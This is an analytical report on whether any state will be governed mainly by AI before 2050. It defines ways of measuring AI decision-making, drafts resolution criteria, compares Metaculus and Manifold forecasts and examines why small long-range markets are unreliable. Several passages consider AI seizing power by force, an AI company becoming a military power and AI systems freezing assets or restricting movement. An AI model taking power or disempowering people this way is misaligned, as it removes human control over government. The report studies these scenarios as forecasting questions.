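# Will any state be governed mainly by AI before 2050? Forecasts, base rates and evidence

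## The question and what would count as yes

The question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems will make most of the governing decisions of any sovereign state or autonomous region before 2050. An autonomous region is a territory inside a state with its own legislature or executive and legally protected powers. Government by algorithm, which some scholars call algocracy, is the use of computer systems to make or shape a state's decisions. Soviet and Chilean planners pursued versions of it in the 1960s and early 1970s, and tax and benefit agencies now settle many routine cases by computer. AI has widened the range of work that a machine could take over, from sorting claims to drafting laws.

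The answer depends heavily on how "most" is measured. A government makes a few decisions that bind everyone and a vast number that each concern one person or firm. AI could decide nearly all the individual cases while people still wrote every law and set every budget.

### What governments decide, and who decides it

Parliaments pass laws and budgets. Cabinets and presidents set policy and appoint ministers, judges and the heads of agencies, and courts give judgments. Agencies sit below these institutions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes American administrative law as starting from the premise that Congress can authorise agencies to make rules and decide cases, within sharp legal limits. Most of their decisions are about individual cases. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection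 regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples such as granting or refusing a benefit, a visa or a permit, fixing a tax liability, and issuing a fine.

A machine can take part in such work without deciding anything. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, sort AI outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A recommendation goes to a person who evaluates it, but it becomes a decision if an organisation applies it automatically. Here, an automated decision means an official decision that takes legal effect without a human considering the individual case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that on the largest political questions AI should clarify the choice and leave people to make it, because a system that resolves trade-offs alone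 can hide value judgments by appearing neutral.

Human sign-off lies between advice and decision. It is a person's formal approval of a machine's output, whether or not the person examines it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks AI agents (systems that choose and carry out the steps of a multi-step task) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs consent. An observer can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. A minister would therefore still decide, at least on paper, as an approver but not as an observer.

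### Three readings and an invented state

"Majority AI decision-making", where AI systems make more than half of a government's decisions, can be read in three ways. By count, every official decision counts equally, so routine tax and benefit cases dominate. By weight, each decision counts according to how much money or liberty and how many people it affects. By final authority, AI must have the last word on laws, budgets and appointments, and no human may ordinarily overrule it.

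In a hypothetical state of five million people, government agencies make 10 million benefit, tax and licence decisions a year, and AI systems settle 9 million of them without human review. The cabinet and parliament make another 500 decisions, all of them human. AI makes about 90% of all these decisions, so the state counts as governed mainly by AI if the test is the number of decisions. It doesn't count if the test is final authority, because humans still hold that, and they would still hold it if the agencies automated the last million cases. A state with an AI legislature and human clerks would get the opposite result on each test.

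The answer by weight depends on the weights. Let a routine decision weigh 1 and let each cabinet or parliamentary decision weigh *w*. The AI share is then

9,000,000 / (10,000,000 + 500*w*)

and it exceeds one half only while *w* is below 16,000.

| Routine decisions that equal one cabinet or parliamentary decision | AI share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 85.7% | Yes |
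| 16,000 | 50.0% | No |
| 100,000 | 15.0% | No |

Weighting decisions by the number of people they affect quickly leads to a no. If a routine decision affects one person and a general law affects all five million, one such law lowers the AI share to 60% and a second lowers it to 45%, even without counting other cabinet and parliamentary decisions. Weighting by money is harder because the same money passes through several decisions. Parliament votes the pension budget, a statute fixes the rate, and an agency finds that an applicant qualifies. AI appears dominant if the money is attributed to the agency's decision, but controls very little if it is attributed to the budget vote.

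The table also overstates AI's share by counting all routine cases equally. Agencies have reason to automate the easy ones first, so the million left to people probably deserve more weight on average. If each counted for more than nine times as much as an automated case, AI would lose its majority even before any laws were counted.

### How forecasting platforms settle a question

Forecasters need to know which of these answers they are predicting. Metaculus is a website whose users submit probabilities. Its community prediction is the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and its administrators declare the outcome of each question. Manifold runs markets in mana, a play currency that can't be turned into cash. Traders buy shares that pay one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.75 implies a 75% chance. The person who created the market declares its outcome, using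 personal judgment if necessary, and moderators overturn the ruling only in exceptional circumstances.

A forecast is only as clear as its resolution criteria, the written rules by which someone later judges the question yes or no. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. If the criteria fail to settle a question, its administrators can call the question ambiguous when the facts are unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording is not. In both cases nobody gets a score. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, settle edge cases in advance and name a fall-back source. It also suggests checking whether a clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitely whether the event happened, a test that "Will AI govern a state?" fails.

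### Borderline cases

The invented state passed by count on the assumption that AI did the work. Much government software is rule-based, meaning that it applies conditions people wrote and does not learn from data. The European Commission excludes software that runs only on human-written rules from its definition of AI, but includes expert systems, which draw inferences from rules and facts that specialists have encoded. A benefits program that draws inferences from an encoded statute could be classified either way. The ICO also holds that a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a rule somebody has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards.

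A cleaner test counts a system as AI only if the part that decides the outcome was trained on data. This test is narrower than the Commission's because it includes a language model that reads and applies the statute but excludes an expert system. The distinction can change the result. If rule-based software handled 4 million of the 9 million automated cases, AI would have handled 5 million, slightly under half of all cases, automated or not.

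The definition also needs to be strict because, if any software counted, some state might already qualify, which would leave nothing to forecast. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, and had to resolve the question as ambiguous because the feature had existed before the question opened.

Human sign-off is the most important borderline case, because a government can put a person at the end of almost any automated process. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO reads this to require a reviewer who assesses each decision before it applies, understands the system, takes the relevant facts into account and has the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks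 are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. Under the Act's looser test for the intelligence services, a decision is not solely automated if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if that person simply clicks "approve" every time.

The stricter test fits what researchers know about human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from the vast majority of the evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. People who review decisions case by case start to rubber-stamp them as volume rises, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It also describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves.

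If 50 officials in the invented state, each working 1,600 hours a year, had to approve the 9 million automated decisions, they would have 32 seconds for each. That is too little to weigh the facts of a benefit claim, so those decisions would still count as the AI's. A low rate of overruling doesn't by itself show that human review is nominal, since an accurate system gives its reviewers few reasons to overrule it. Whether reviewers have the time, training and authority to do so is better evidence. A government's own assurance that humans are meaningfully involved is not enough, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

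An official title or an announced plan is not enough to count as yes. Albania has given an AI system called Diella the rank of minister, and the United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to move government work to AI agents, but neither act by itself shows who decides. AI could also come to govern in practice before the law recognizes it. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process information, and argues that whoever or whatever selects the documents and drafts the options can gain governing power while the right to decide stays where it was. Niu's model is imperial China, where Tang emperors after the An Lushan rebellion used palace eunuchs to carry orders quickly, and these messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first.

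Suppose a parliament passes every AI-drafted bill unread. Those laws belong to the AI by count and by weight, because nobody meaningfully considered them. They don't belong to it by final authority as long as members are free to vote no, but they would if a binding convention prevented members from refusing. Similarly, in some constitutional monarchies the monarch signs every bill that parliament passes, and few people would call that signature a power to overrule.

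An AI system would count whether it seized power or received it by law, since the question is who governs. The two routes need separate estimates, because evidence about constitutions and political incentives bears on a legal grant of power but hardly at all on a seizure. A state whose dictator uses AI to take or keep power would not count by the test of final authority, because the dictator has the last word.

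Self-declared micronations do not count, because anyone can proclaim a republic on a private island and name a chatbot as its president. Cities and special economic zones count only if they meet the definition of an autonomous region.

The arrangement should last at least a year, which covers a full budget and tax cycle and rules out publicity stunts and emergency handovers of a few weeks.

### Model resolution criteria

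All three readings share some terms. The territory must be a UN member or observer state, Kosovo, Taiwan, or an autonomous region. The arrangement must last at least 365 consecutive days, all before 1 January 2050, so it must begin by 1 January 2049. AI means a system in which the part that determines the outcome was trained on data. A decision counts as the AI's unless a human was meaningfully involved, in the ICO's sense.

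Official statistics are the first source of evidence, followed by figures from a national audit office or an international organisation. If none of these has published a usable figure, a panel named when the question opens decides on the public record, much as Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for its most important questions. Defaulting to "no" when figures are missing would bias the result, and figures may be hardest to find where automation has gone furthest. In a cross-national comparison for 2016 to 2024, Niu found fewer publicly visible AI failures in states with more administrative capacity and digitisation. The test is deliberately limited, and incident records cannot separate hidden failures from absent ones, but the finding is reason enough not to treat a lack of published evidence as proof that the answer is "no".

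- By count, the answer is yes if AI systems took more than half of all official decisions during the 365 days. Each law, budget, appointment, judgment and individual ruling counts once. One formal ruling is one decision, however many calculations lie behind it.

- By weight, the answer is yes if AI decisions carried more than half of the total on at least two of three measures: public money raised or spent, days of detention ordered, and people bound. Money counts once, at the last decision that left room for judgment. A flat-rate pension that follows from age alone therefore goes to the legislature that set it, and a disability award goes to whoever weighed the medical evidence.

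- By final authority, the answer is yes if law or binding convention gave AI systems the last word on laws, the annual budget and senior appointments, all three together, and the systems used that power during the 365 days. A ministerial veto, a free vote in parliament or a power to take the authority back by ordinary statute makes the answer no. An emergency off switch does not, and nor does the possibility of a constitutional amendment, since both lie outside the ordinary course. Review by human courts for legality is also compatible with a yes, because human parliaments in many countries work under the same check.

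## Forecasts on prediction platforms

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to have a question on whether AI will govern a sovereign state or an autonomous region. Real-money exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi could have one. Metaculus and Manifold both have questions on related events, such as an AI president of the United States, an AI that wins an election, or a city that lets AI make some of its decisions. These can serve as proxies, but each differs from the real question in territory, deadline or standard of proof.

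The forecasts date from between March 2025 and June 2026, except for a few older figures that show how opinion has moved. On Metaculus's date questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range of years, and the site publishes the quartiles of the combined forecast. A lower quartile of 2030 means a 25% chance that the event happens before 2030, and a median of 2040 means a 50% chance that it happens before 2040.

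### An AI president of the United States

Platform users disagree widely about when an AI might become president. Metaculus' *When will the United States have an AI president?* (2023) had 27 forecasters on 3 October 2025. Their lower quartile was 2203, and their median was later than 2299, the last year on the scale. They put 65.4% of their probability after 2299, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of an AI president by then.

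Manifold's market *Will AI become president by 2060* stood at 8% on 24 March 2026, with five traders. Another Manifold market, on an AI president before 2040, stood at 6% on 10 June 2026, with 20 traders.

The Metaculus quartile caps the chance before 2050 at 25% but doesn't narrow it further. If the forecasters had spread that 25% evenly over the 177 years to 2203, they would be giving an AI president about a 2% chance by 2040, 3.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2060. Both Manifold prices are well above that. The two sites could still agree about 2060 if the Metaculus forecasters had put a third of the 25% before that year. Forecasters who expect AI's place in politics to be settled in the next few decades might do so, but the quartiles alone don't show whether they did.

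Manifold's two prices are hard to reconcile. They imply a 6% chance of an AI president across the three terms that begin between now and 2040, but only two more percentage points across the five that begin between 2040 and the 2060 market's deadline. That would make an AI president five times less likely per term in the later period, after decades of further technical progress. The two markets have different traders, and neither group had to make its price consistent with the other's.

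Manifold's *Will an AI hold a high national office in the United States* adds another inconsistency. Its deadline is also the start of 2040, and it covers the vice-presidency, both houses of Congress and the Supreme Court as well as the presidency. An AI must be at least as likely to hold one of these offices as to be president, yet this market stood at only 4% on 12 July 2025, with six traders, compared with 6% for an AI president. The two figures are eleven months apart, so traders may have changed their minds, or they may have applied a looser idea of an AI president in the 6% market.

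The high-office market has four criteria. The AI must be a non-human entity, not a person with AI assistance. It must be able to make decisions autonomously, be legally eligible for the office, and hold it officially with authority to use its powers. An AI with only a ceremonial title would not qualify, nor would one that ran a senator's office unofficially.

The 2060 market is stricter about the law, because the AI must meet every constitutional requirement for the presidency, including the minimum age of 35. The last regular inauguration before the deadline is in January 2057, so on a literal reading the winning system must have existed by January 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. An AI that took office before 2050 would have to date from January 2014 or earlier. A constitutional amendment or a generous view of when an AI system is "born" could remove this obstacle. The price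 therefore reflects opinions about American constitutional law as much as opinions about AI.

Both markets also leave out most ways an AI could seize power. If an AI took control of the United States by force, the answer would remain "no" unless the AI also secured its own legal recognition. This gap may matter because the presidency itself may not last. On 16 December 2025, the 21 traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. presidency still exist until each of these years' elections?* put the chance that it would still exist in 2048 at 70%. That market resolves to "no" only if the government abolishes the office or the current American regime ends. One commenter expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to disrupt political institutions severely. An AI could hold power in some futures without a presidency, but all such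 futures would count as "no" in the markets on an AI president.

Even a lawful AI president would not meet the test of final authority, because human members of Congress would still vote on laws and budgets and could override a veto, and senators would confirm senior appointments.

### Votes for an AI and trials in a city

The probability is much higher when a question covers any country and any level of government. Manifold's *Will any AI or algorithm be elected as a state official* stood at 28% on 14 April 2025, with 29 traders. An AI must win at least 10,000 votes by 2040, in any constituency of any UN member state. A person can be the legal candidate if the campaign presents the AI as the real one and gives voters the impression that it will write the laws and cast the votes. The rules don't require an audit of whether it does, and they allow the developers to change its code during the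 term.

The market's creator defended the vote threshold because they wanted to learn whether large numbers of people trust AI more than humans to make public decisions. They noted that a council candidate in some Brazilian municipalities can win with 45 votes, which one large family or company could supply.

The 28% is compatible with the 4% for high American office, although both run to 2040. The broader market also includes every other UN member state and every local council, and it allows a human to hold the seat. A politician who promised to follow an AI and then ignored it would count, because the test is what the campaign told voters. Even an AI that did control its seat would have only one vote among many.

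Manifold's *Will any US city experiment with AI-managed governance* comes closest to asking about an AI-led city. It stood at 77% on 4 November 2025, with nine traders and a deadline of 2035. For the market to resolve yes, an American municipal body must formally approve a trial that gives an AI system "meaningful decision-making authority" in at least one area of city government. Advisory tools and clerical automation don't count. Qualifying examples include an AI that makes initial zoning or permit decisions, an AI agent that directs emergency services or utilities, and AI budget recommendations that a city adopts with little revision.

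This market is the nearest proxy for AI making most decisions by count, since permits and zoning cases are the sort of routine decision that makes up most of the count. It is still a distant proxy, because a single trial is enough for it to resolve yes, and that trial may run under human oversight. If an official seriously reviewed each permit, the UK regulator's test of meaningful human involvement would treat the decision as the official's. A trial would also barely change the count. In the hypothetical state with 10 million routine decisions a year, a city that let AI decide 10,000 permits would raise the AI share by 0.1 percentage points.

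On 10 June 2026, the 108 traders in another Manifold market put a 56% chance on full automation of more than 97% of all jobs before 2075. That would presumably include most government clerical jobs, but the deadline is 25 years after 2050, so the forecast offers little evidence about what will happen by then.

### Freezing assets and using lethal force

Some forecasts concern how serious AI's decisions are, which bears on the reading by weight. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* defines that phrase as AI systems cutting large numbers of people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work. It stood at 34% on 6 March 2025, with five traders. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, developed the question for a study of catastrophic risk from AI. The question resolves yes if credible sources report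 any one of five events. The last column applies each threshold to the invented state of five million people, assuming all are citizens and four million are of voting age.

| What AI systems do | Threshold within one country | People affected in the invented state |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | At least 1% of the population, for a year or more; or domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | 50,000 |
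| Stop people voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens, in a national election in a liberal democracy | 200,000 |
| Restrict movement | More than 3% of residents, for at least three months | More than 150,000 |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population, for at least three months | More than 500,000 |
| Restrict housing or employment by law | More than 5% of citizens, for at least a year | More than 250,000 |

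Some of these thresholds are much closer to existing practice than others. According to the question text, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If each account had belonged to a different person, that would have been more than 1% of the British population. A similar wave of freezes would then count if they lasted long enough and AI was responsible. Travel bans are much further from the movement threshold. The American No Fly List held 81,000 people in 2016, less than a hundredth of the number required in the United States.

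In the British example, a private bank's fraud-detection system could freeze the accounts, so the question could also resolve yes without involving a government. It is also unclear from the criteria when an AI system is "responsible" for a restriction that an official has approved. A commenter objected that the thresholds are far from what most people would understand by disempowerment, and suggested that an AI takeover of a national government would fit the word better. The objection is sound for forecasting AI government, because a state could meet one of the thresholds through a single agency while people made almost all of its other important decisions.

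Forecasters are much more confident about autonomous weapons. In May 2025, Metaculus opened a question on when a G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons with "no human-in-the-loop". On 14 November 2025, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was May 2031, with quartiles of April 2029 and July 2037. Their forecasts implied a 92.6% chance that this would happen by January 2050.

"No human in the loop" means that nobody has to approve each use of force. The forecast is therefore evidence that governments will automate some grave decisions as well as trivial ones. But it concerns a battlefield decision, which commanders limit in advance by choosing the weapon, target area and rules of engagement. A state could deploy such weapons and still have people set its taxes, pass its laws and decide whom to detain.

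### Constitutions, democracy and corporate power

An AI with final authority would probably need some constitutional basis, so a forecast about constitutions seems relevant. Metaculus' *When will artificial intelligence be mentioned in a constitution* (2022) covers only major sovereign countries. On 4 July 2025, it had 51 forecasters and a median of May 2039, with quartiles of April 2029 and February 2059. These figures were the same in March. If the probability between the median and the upper quartile is spread evenly, the chance of a mention before 2050 is about 63%.

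However, a constitutional mention of AI could make government by AI more or less likely. A constitution might instruct the state to develop the technology, but it might also ban AI from public office or guarantee citizens a human decision-maker, either of which would make government by AI less likely. The restriction to major countries also excludes many of the small states that could end up governed mainly by AI.

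Two further questions belong to a Metaculus series about the world after AGI. *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (Metaculus user will_aldred, 2024) had a median forecast of 13% from 36 forecasters on 9 November 2025, with quartiles of 8.2% and 25.3%. The 13% is an amount, most likely the share of the world's people who live in liberal democracies, and not the chance that democracy survives.

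A related Metaculus question suggests that this is the unit. It lists 1.047 billion people as living in liberal democracies in 2023, about 13% of humanity, and its forecasters expected 1.15 billion in 2032, roughly the same share. On this reading, the typical forecaster expects AGI to leave the extent of liberal democracy largely unchanged.

The 13% forecast matches the current share of people living in liberal democracies, so it more plausibly implies little change in that share than a collapse of democracy more broadly. In Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), which used a broader definition, 29 forecasters expected 52.5% of people to live in a democracy in 2040. A fall from there to 13% would be a collapse. Forecasters have also become less hopeful about large gains. An earlier Metaculus forecast, with 31 participants, had almost the same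 median but an upper quartile of 33.7%.

On either definition, a country's level of democracy is weak evidence of whether humans or AI make its government's decisions. A human dictator could abolish elections without giving AI any authority, and a liberal democracy could let AI decide most of its benefit and tax cases.

The question about corporate power has a similar limitation, because a company with an army could threaten or replace a government while its human executives gave the orders. On *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), 55 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 10% in January 2025, with quartiles of 5% and 26%. By 9 November 2025, 59 forecasters put it at 6%. Forecasters also gave a 6% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI, and a 20% chance that the US government would take control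 of an American AI company or project before 2029.

Both post-AGI forecasts depend on conditions. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) tells forecasters to assume, unless a question indicates otherwise, that AGI has not caused human extinction. For the five-year mark to fall before 2050, AGI must arrive by the end of 2044. If *p* is the chance that it does so without causing extinction, the chance that an AI company is a military power at a five-year mark before 2050 is

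0.06 × *p*

or at most 6%. Anything that happens later than five years after AGI falls outside the question, even if it happens before 2050.

### The forecasts compared

The last column shows the interpretation of majority AI decision-making closest to each forecast. Even under that interpretation, none of the forecasts would settle this report's question.

| Event | Platform | Forecasters or traders | Forecast | Date of forecast | Nearest reading |
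|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI president of the US | Metaculus | 27 | Lower quartile 2203, median after 2299 | 3 Oct 2025 | Final authority, for one office |
| AI president of the US before 2040 | Manifold | 20 | 6% | 10 June 2026 | Final authority, for one office |
| AI president of the US by January 2060 | Manifold | 5 | 8% | 24 Mar 2026 | Final authority, for one office |
| AI in high US office before 2040 | Manifold | 6 | 4% | 12 July 2025 | Final authority, for one office or seat |
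| AI wins 10,000 votes anywhere by 2040 | Manifold | 29 | 28% | 14 Apr 2025 | Final authority, but only in appearance |
| US city tries AI-managed governance by 2035 | Manifold | 9 | 77% | 4 Nov 2025 | Count, in one city |
| Administrative disempowerment before 2030 | Manifold | 5 | 34% | 6 Mar 2025 | Weight, without a majority |
| G-20 state fields fully autonomous lethal weapons | Metaculus | 17 | Median May 2031, about 93% before 2050 | 14 Nov 2025 | Weight, in warfare only |
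| Major country's constitution mentions AI | Metaculus | 51 | Median May 2039 | 4 July 2025 | None; possible legal step to final authority |
| Extent of democracy five years after AGI | Metaculus | 36 | 13%, probably of world population | 9 Nov 2025 | None |
| AI company is a military power five years after AGI | Metaculus | 59 | 6% | 9 Nov 2025 | None; bears on seizure |
| US presidency still exists in 2048 | Manifold | 21 | 70% | 16 Dec 2025 | None; bears on seizure |

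### What the forecasts imply about 2050

Forecasters generally think AI is more likely to take over particular decisions than to hold high office. They give high chances to a city trial and to autonomous weapons, but single-digit percentage chances to an AI holding high American office within the next few decades. Different deadlines don't explain this gap, because the city trial has an earlier deadline than any of the forecasts about American offices. The gap fits the view that AI is more likely to make most of a state's decisions than to hold final authority over most of them. The ranking of these forecasts is more credible than the individual probabilities, several of which come from fewer than ten people.

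It is much harder to turn any of these prices into a probability for the whole question. A forecast sets an upper limit only if AI government would necessarily involve the event it describes. An AI could gain final authority in a small state without becoming president of the United States, winning an election or appearing in a major country's constitution, so none of those forecasts sets an upper limit. They don't set a lower limit either, because an AI could win a council seat, or a city could try out AI permits, while people still governed every state.

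Extending the American forecasts to other countries doesn't work either. The question covers 197 states (193 UN members, two observers, Kosovo and Taiwan), besides the autonomous regions. As an illustration, suppose each had the 4% chance of an AI in high office by 2040 that Manifold's traders gave the United States. If the states' outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one state had such an official would be

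1 − 0.96¹⁹⁷

or more than 99.9%. If all the states moved together, it would be 4%. With independent outcomes and a chance of only 0.1% per state, it would be about 18%. The result depends on how closely governments follow one another, which the market doesn't measure, and on whether the true American figure is 4% or a small fraction of that.

Such small differences are hard to measure with a play-money market that has six traders and a deadline more than a decade away. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the post-AGI series, advises readers to examine forecasters' reasoning on certain long-term questions before giving their predictions much weight.

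Opper's poll *Will a country be run by an AI in the future?* asked 13 language models almost this exact question. As of 17 May 2026, none had chosen "before 2050", one had chosen "before 2070", eight "before 2100", one a later date and three "never". The poll is a curiosity, and it doesn't imply a probability of zero for 2050, because each model could give only its top answer.

The proxies also give little information about a seizure of power, because almost none of the forecasts in the table would count an AI that took over a state by force. The two American office markets with published criteria require an AI to hold office lawfully, the post-AGI series excludes extinction, and the question about a military power concerns a company. Anyone who thinks such a takeover is likely should therefore put the chance of AI government higher than the low prices for AI officeholders suggest.

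## How reliable small forecasts about distant events are

A market price is informative when people who disagree with it can profit by trading, and a crowd's median when its members have learned from their earlier mistakes. Neither condition holds well for a question that closes in 2060 or 2300, and having few participants makes matters worse. Even if five forecasters were drawn at random from a larger community, there would be a one-in-16 chance that all five were on the same side of that community's median, and people who volunteer to predict an AI president aren't a random sample.

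### Waiting until 2060 for a small profit

The Manifold market on an AI becoming US president by January 2060 stood at 8%. A trader certain that this won't happen can buy a "no" share for 0.92 mana and collect 1 mana about 34 years later. The annual return is

(1 / 0.92)^(1/34) − 1 ≈ 0.25%

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains why such a price can go uncorrected. Bettors pay now and collect later, so anyone who prefers money sooner values a share at less than its chance of paying out. For a trader who wants 5% a year, 1 mana in 2060 is worth 0.19 today. Even a "no" share that is certain to win is worth only 0.19 to that trader, but it costs 0.92. A "yes" share at 0.08 is worth buying only if the trader puts the chance of an AI president above 42%. If such traders had to hold their shares until 2060, nobody who put the chance between 0% and 42% would gain by trading, so the 8% price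 is compatible with any belief in that range.

The effect pulls prices towards 50%, so it inflates low ones. The essay's example is a 3% price on Jesus returning in 2026. "Yes" bettors also have a shorter wait if they are right, because "yes" pays as soon as the event happens and "no" pays only at the deadline. A "no" bettor could sell early if the "yes" price fell, but would need another trader to buy.

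Betting real money doesn't remove the problem. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) argues that fees, long waits and betting limits keep informed traders from correcting prices on real-money prediction markets. PredictIt, for example, limited bets to $850, which is too little for a bank to hire statisticians.

Traders sometimes leave even a riskless profit unclaimed. Manifold's market on the survival of the US presidency gave it a 69% chance of lasting until the 2052 election and a 73% chance of lasting until the 2056 election. The second figure should not have been higher, because the presidency can't last until 2056 without lasting until 2052. A trader could have bought one "yes" share for 2052 and one "no" share for 2056 for a total of 0.96 mana, and at least one of them had to pay 1. If the presidency survived, though, the profit would be only about 0.15% a year.

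Manifold's interest-free loans let traders recover most of their stake before a market resolves, but this market doesn't qualify because Manifold lends only against markets with more than 10 traders. According to the essay, Manifold returns 1% of the stake still locked up each day, or about 97% of the original stake within a year, and the trader repays the loan when the market resolves. If this market qualified, the loans would turn the "no" buyer's loss of 0.73 mana per share, in today's value at a 5% discount rate, into a gain of 0.003. Manifold also caps a free user's total loans at the value of their portfolio minus their debts, so a loan against a distant bet reduces what they can borrow against a quicker one.

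Paying interest on open positions would work better. Manifold paid 5% a year on them in January 2026, according to its *New financial system* (2026). At that rate, a "no" share bought at 0.92 would have earned more interest in two years than the 0.08 profit on the bet. Manifold soon withdrew the payments, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect them. One user complained of having no mana left for a three-year market with a total return above 5%, or about 1.6% a year. That is more than six times the annual return on the 2060 bet.

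Some users doubt that rates of return explain much. A commenter on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) argues that most people ignore small differences in expected profit and avoid long-term markets because they get no feedback and because Manifold may not exist in 2029. If Manifold had a 1% chance each year of closing without paying out, it would have a 71% chance of surviving the 34 years until the 2060 bet resolves. Buying a "no" share at 0.92 would then lose money on average, even for a trader who was certain of the answer and didn't mind waiting.

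### How one trade moves a market

On Manifold, a program called a market maker sells shares from a pool, so a buyer doesn't need to find a seller. A comment on *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025) gives its formula for yes-or-no markets:

yᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ = k

probability = pn / (pn + (1 − p)y)

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares in the pool, *k* stays constant during a trade, and *p* depends on the market's opening probability. If the market opened at 50%, *p* is 0.5, so the program keeps *y* × *n* constant and the probability is *n* / (*y* + *n*).

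The page for the 2060 market shows figures of 100 and 280 mana, apparently its liquidity and its total trading volume. Suppose that it opened at 50% with 100 shares of each kind, and ignore fees. At 8% the pool holds about 339 "yes" and 29.5 "no" shares, whose product is 10,000. Someone now spends 20 mana on "yes". As Manifold's *Maniswap* describes, the program converts the money into 20 shares of each kind, adds them to the pool, and gives the buyer enough "yes" shares to restore the product. That leaves 202 "yes" and 49.5 "no", and the price becomes

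49.5 / (202 + 49.5) ≈ 20%

New users get 1,000 mana free, and one of them could more than double the forecast by spending 20. Pushing it back down costs much more, because "no" shares are far more expensive than "yes" shares when the forecast is low.

| Trade | Cost in mana | Change in price | Result if no AI becomes president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "yes" | 20 | 8% to 20% | Lose 20 |
| Buy "no" to reverse that trade | 137 | 20% to 8% | Gain 20 |
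| Buy "no" to push the price down to 1% | 656 | 8% to 1% | Gain 19 |

Small differences between such markets therefore mean very little. Manifold's market on an AI in high American office stood at 4%, while traders gave an AI president alone 6%. If the first market's pool opened at 50% with 170 mana, as its page seems to indicate, a purchase of about 8 mana would have raised its price to 6%.

A median is harder to move. On a Metaculus question with 27 forecasters, a newcomer can shift an unweighted median only part of the way to the next forecast, however extreme their view. But the forecasters have little reason to think hard about the answer.

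### Feedback on a question that closes in 2300

Metaculus opened its question on an AI president of the United States in May 2023 and will close it in January 2300, nearly 277 years later. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score is averaged over a question's whole scheduled life, with zeros for any time left after an early resolution. If an AI took office in January 2049, the question would have run for about 9% of its scheduled life, and a forecaster who had averaged 50 points until then would receive fewer than five. If no AI ever took office, the question would not be scored until 2300, after everyone forecasting today had died.

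Metaculus has a good reason for the zeros. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as "yes", so without the zeros, forecasters could game the scoring by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. The site's scoring rule is "proper", meaning people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. But a score that arrives in 2300 gives them little incentive to do research now, and they can't learn from it that their guesses are too high.

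### Loose criteria and low probabilities

A forecast gives the chance that a question will resolve "yes", which can differ from the chance of the event people have in mind. Let *p* now be the chance of the real event, *f* the chance that something lesser counts as "yes" when the event hasn't happened, and *m* the chance that the event happens but doesn't count. The probability of a "yes" resolution is

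*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If *f* and *m* are both 5%, an event with a 50% chance still gets 50%, because the errors cancel out. An event with a 1% chance gets 5.9%, and most of that figure comes from errors in wording or judging.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a false "yes" of this kind. Polymarket asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its criteria relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. The price had fallen towards zero when, a few hours before resolution, the map changed to show the town as captured. The market resolved "yes", although Russia had not taken the town, and the institute later said the change was unapproved. Markets can also produce a false "no". After American forces bombed Venezuela and seized its president, Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion under its definition.

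Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month, so a few notorious cases are compatible with a low rate of wrong resolutions. But even a low rate can distort the prices of rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a 1% chance of a false "yes" resolution roughly doubles the price of a "yes" share.

### Accuracy over longer periods

Researchers have few old forecasts to check. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a hobbyist site founded in 2008, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column gives the score forecasters would have got if they had been perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, events they rated at 20% happened 20% of the time.

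| Time from forecast to outcome | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

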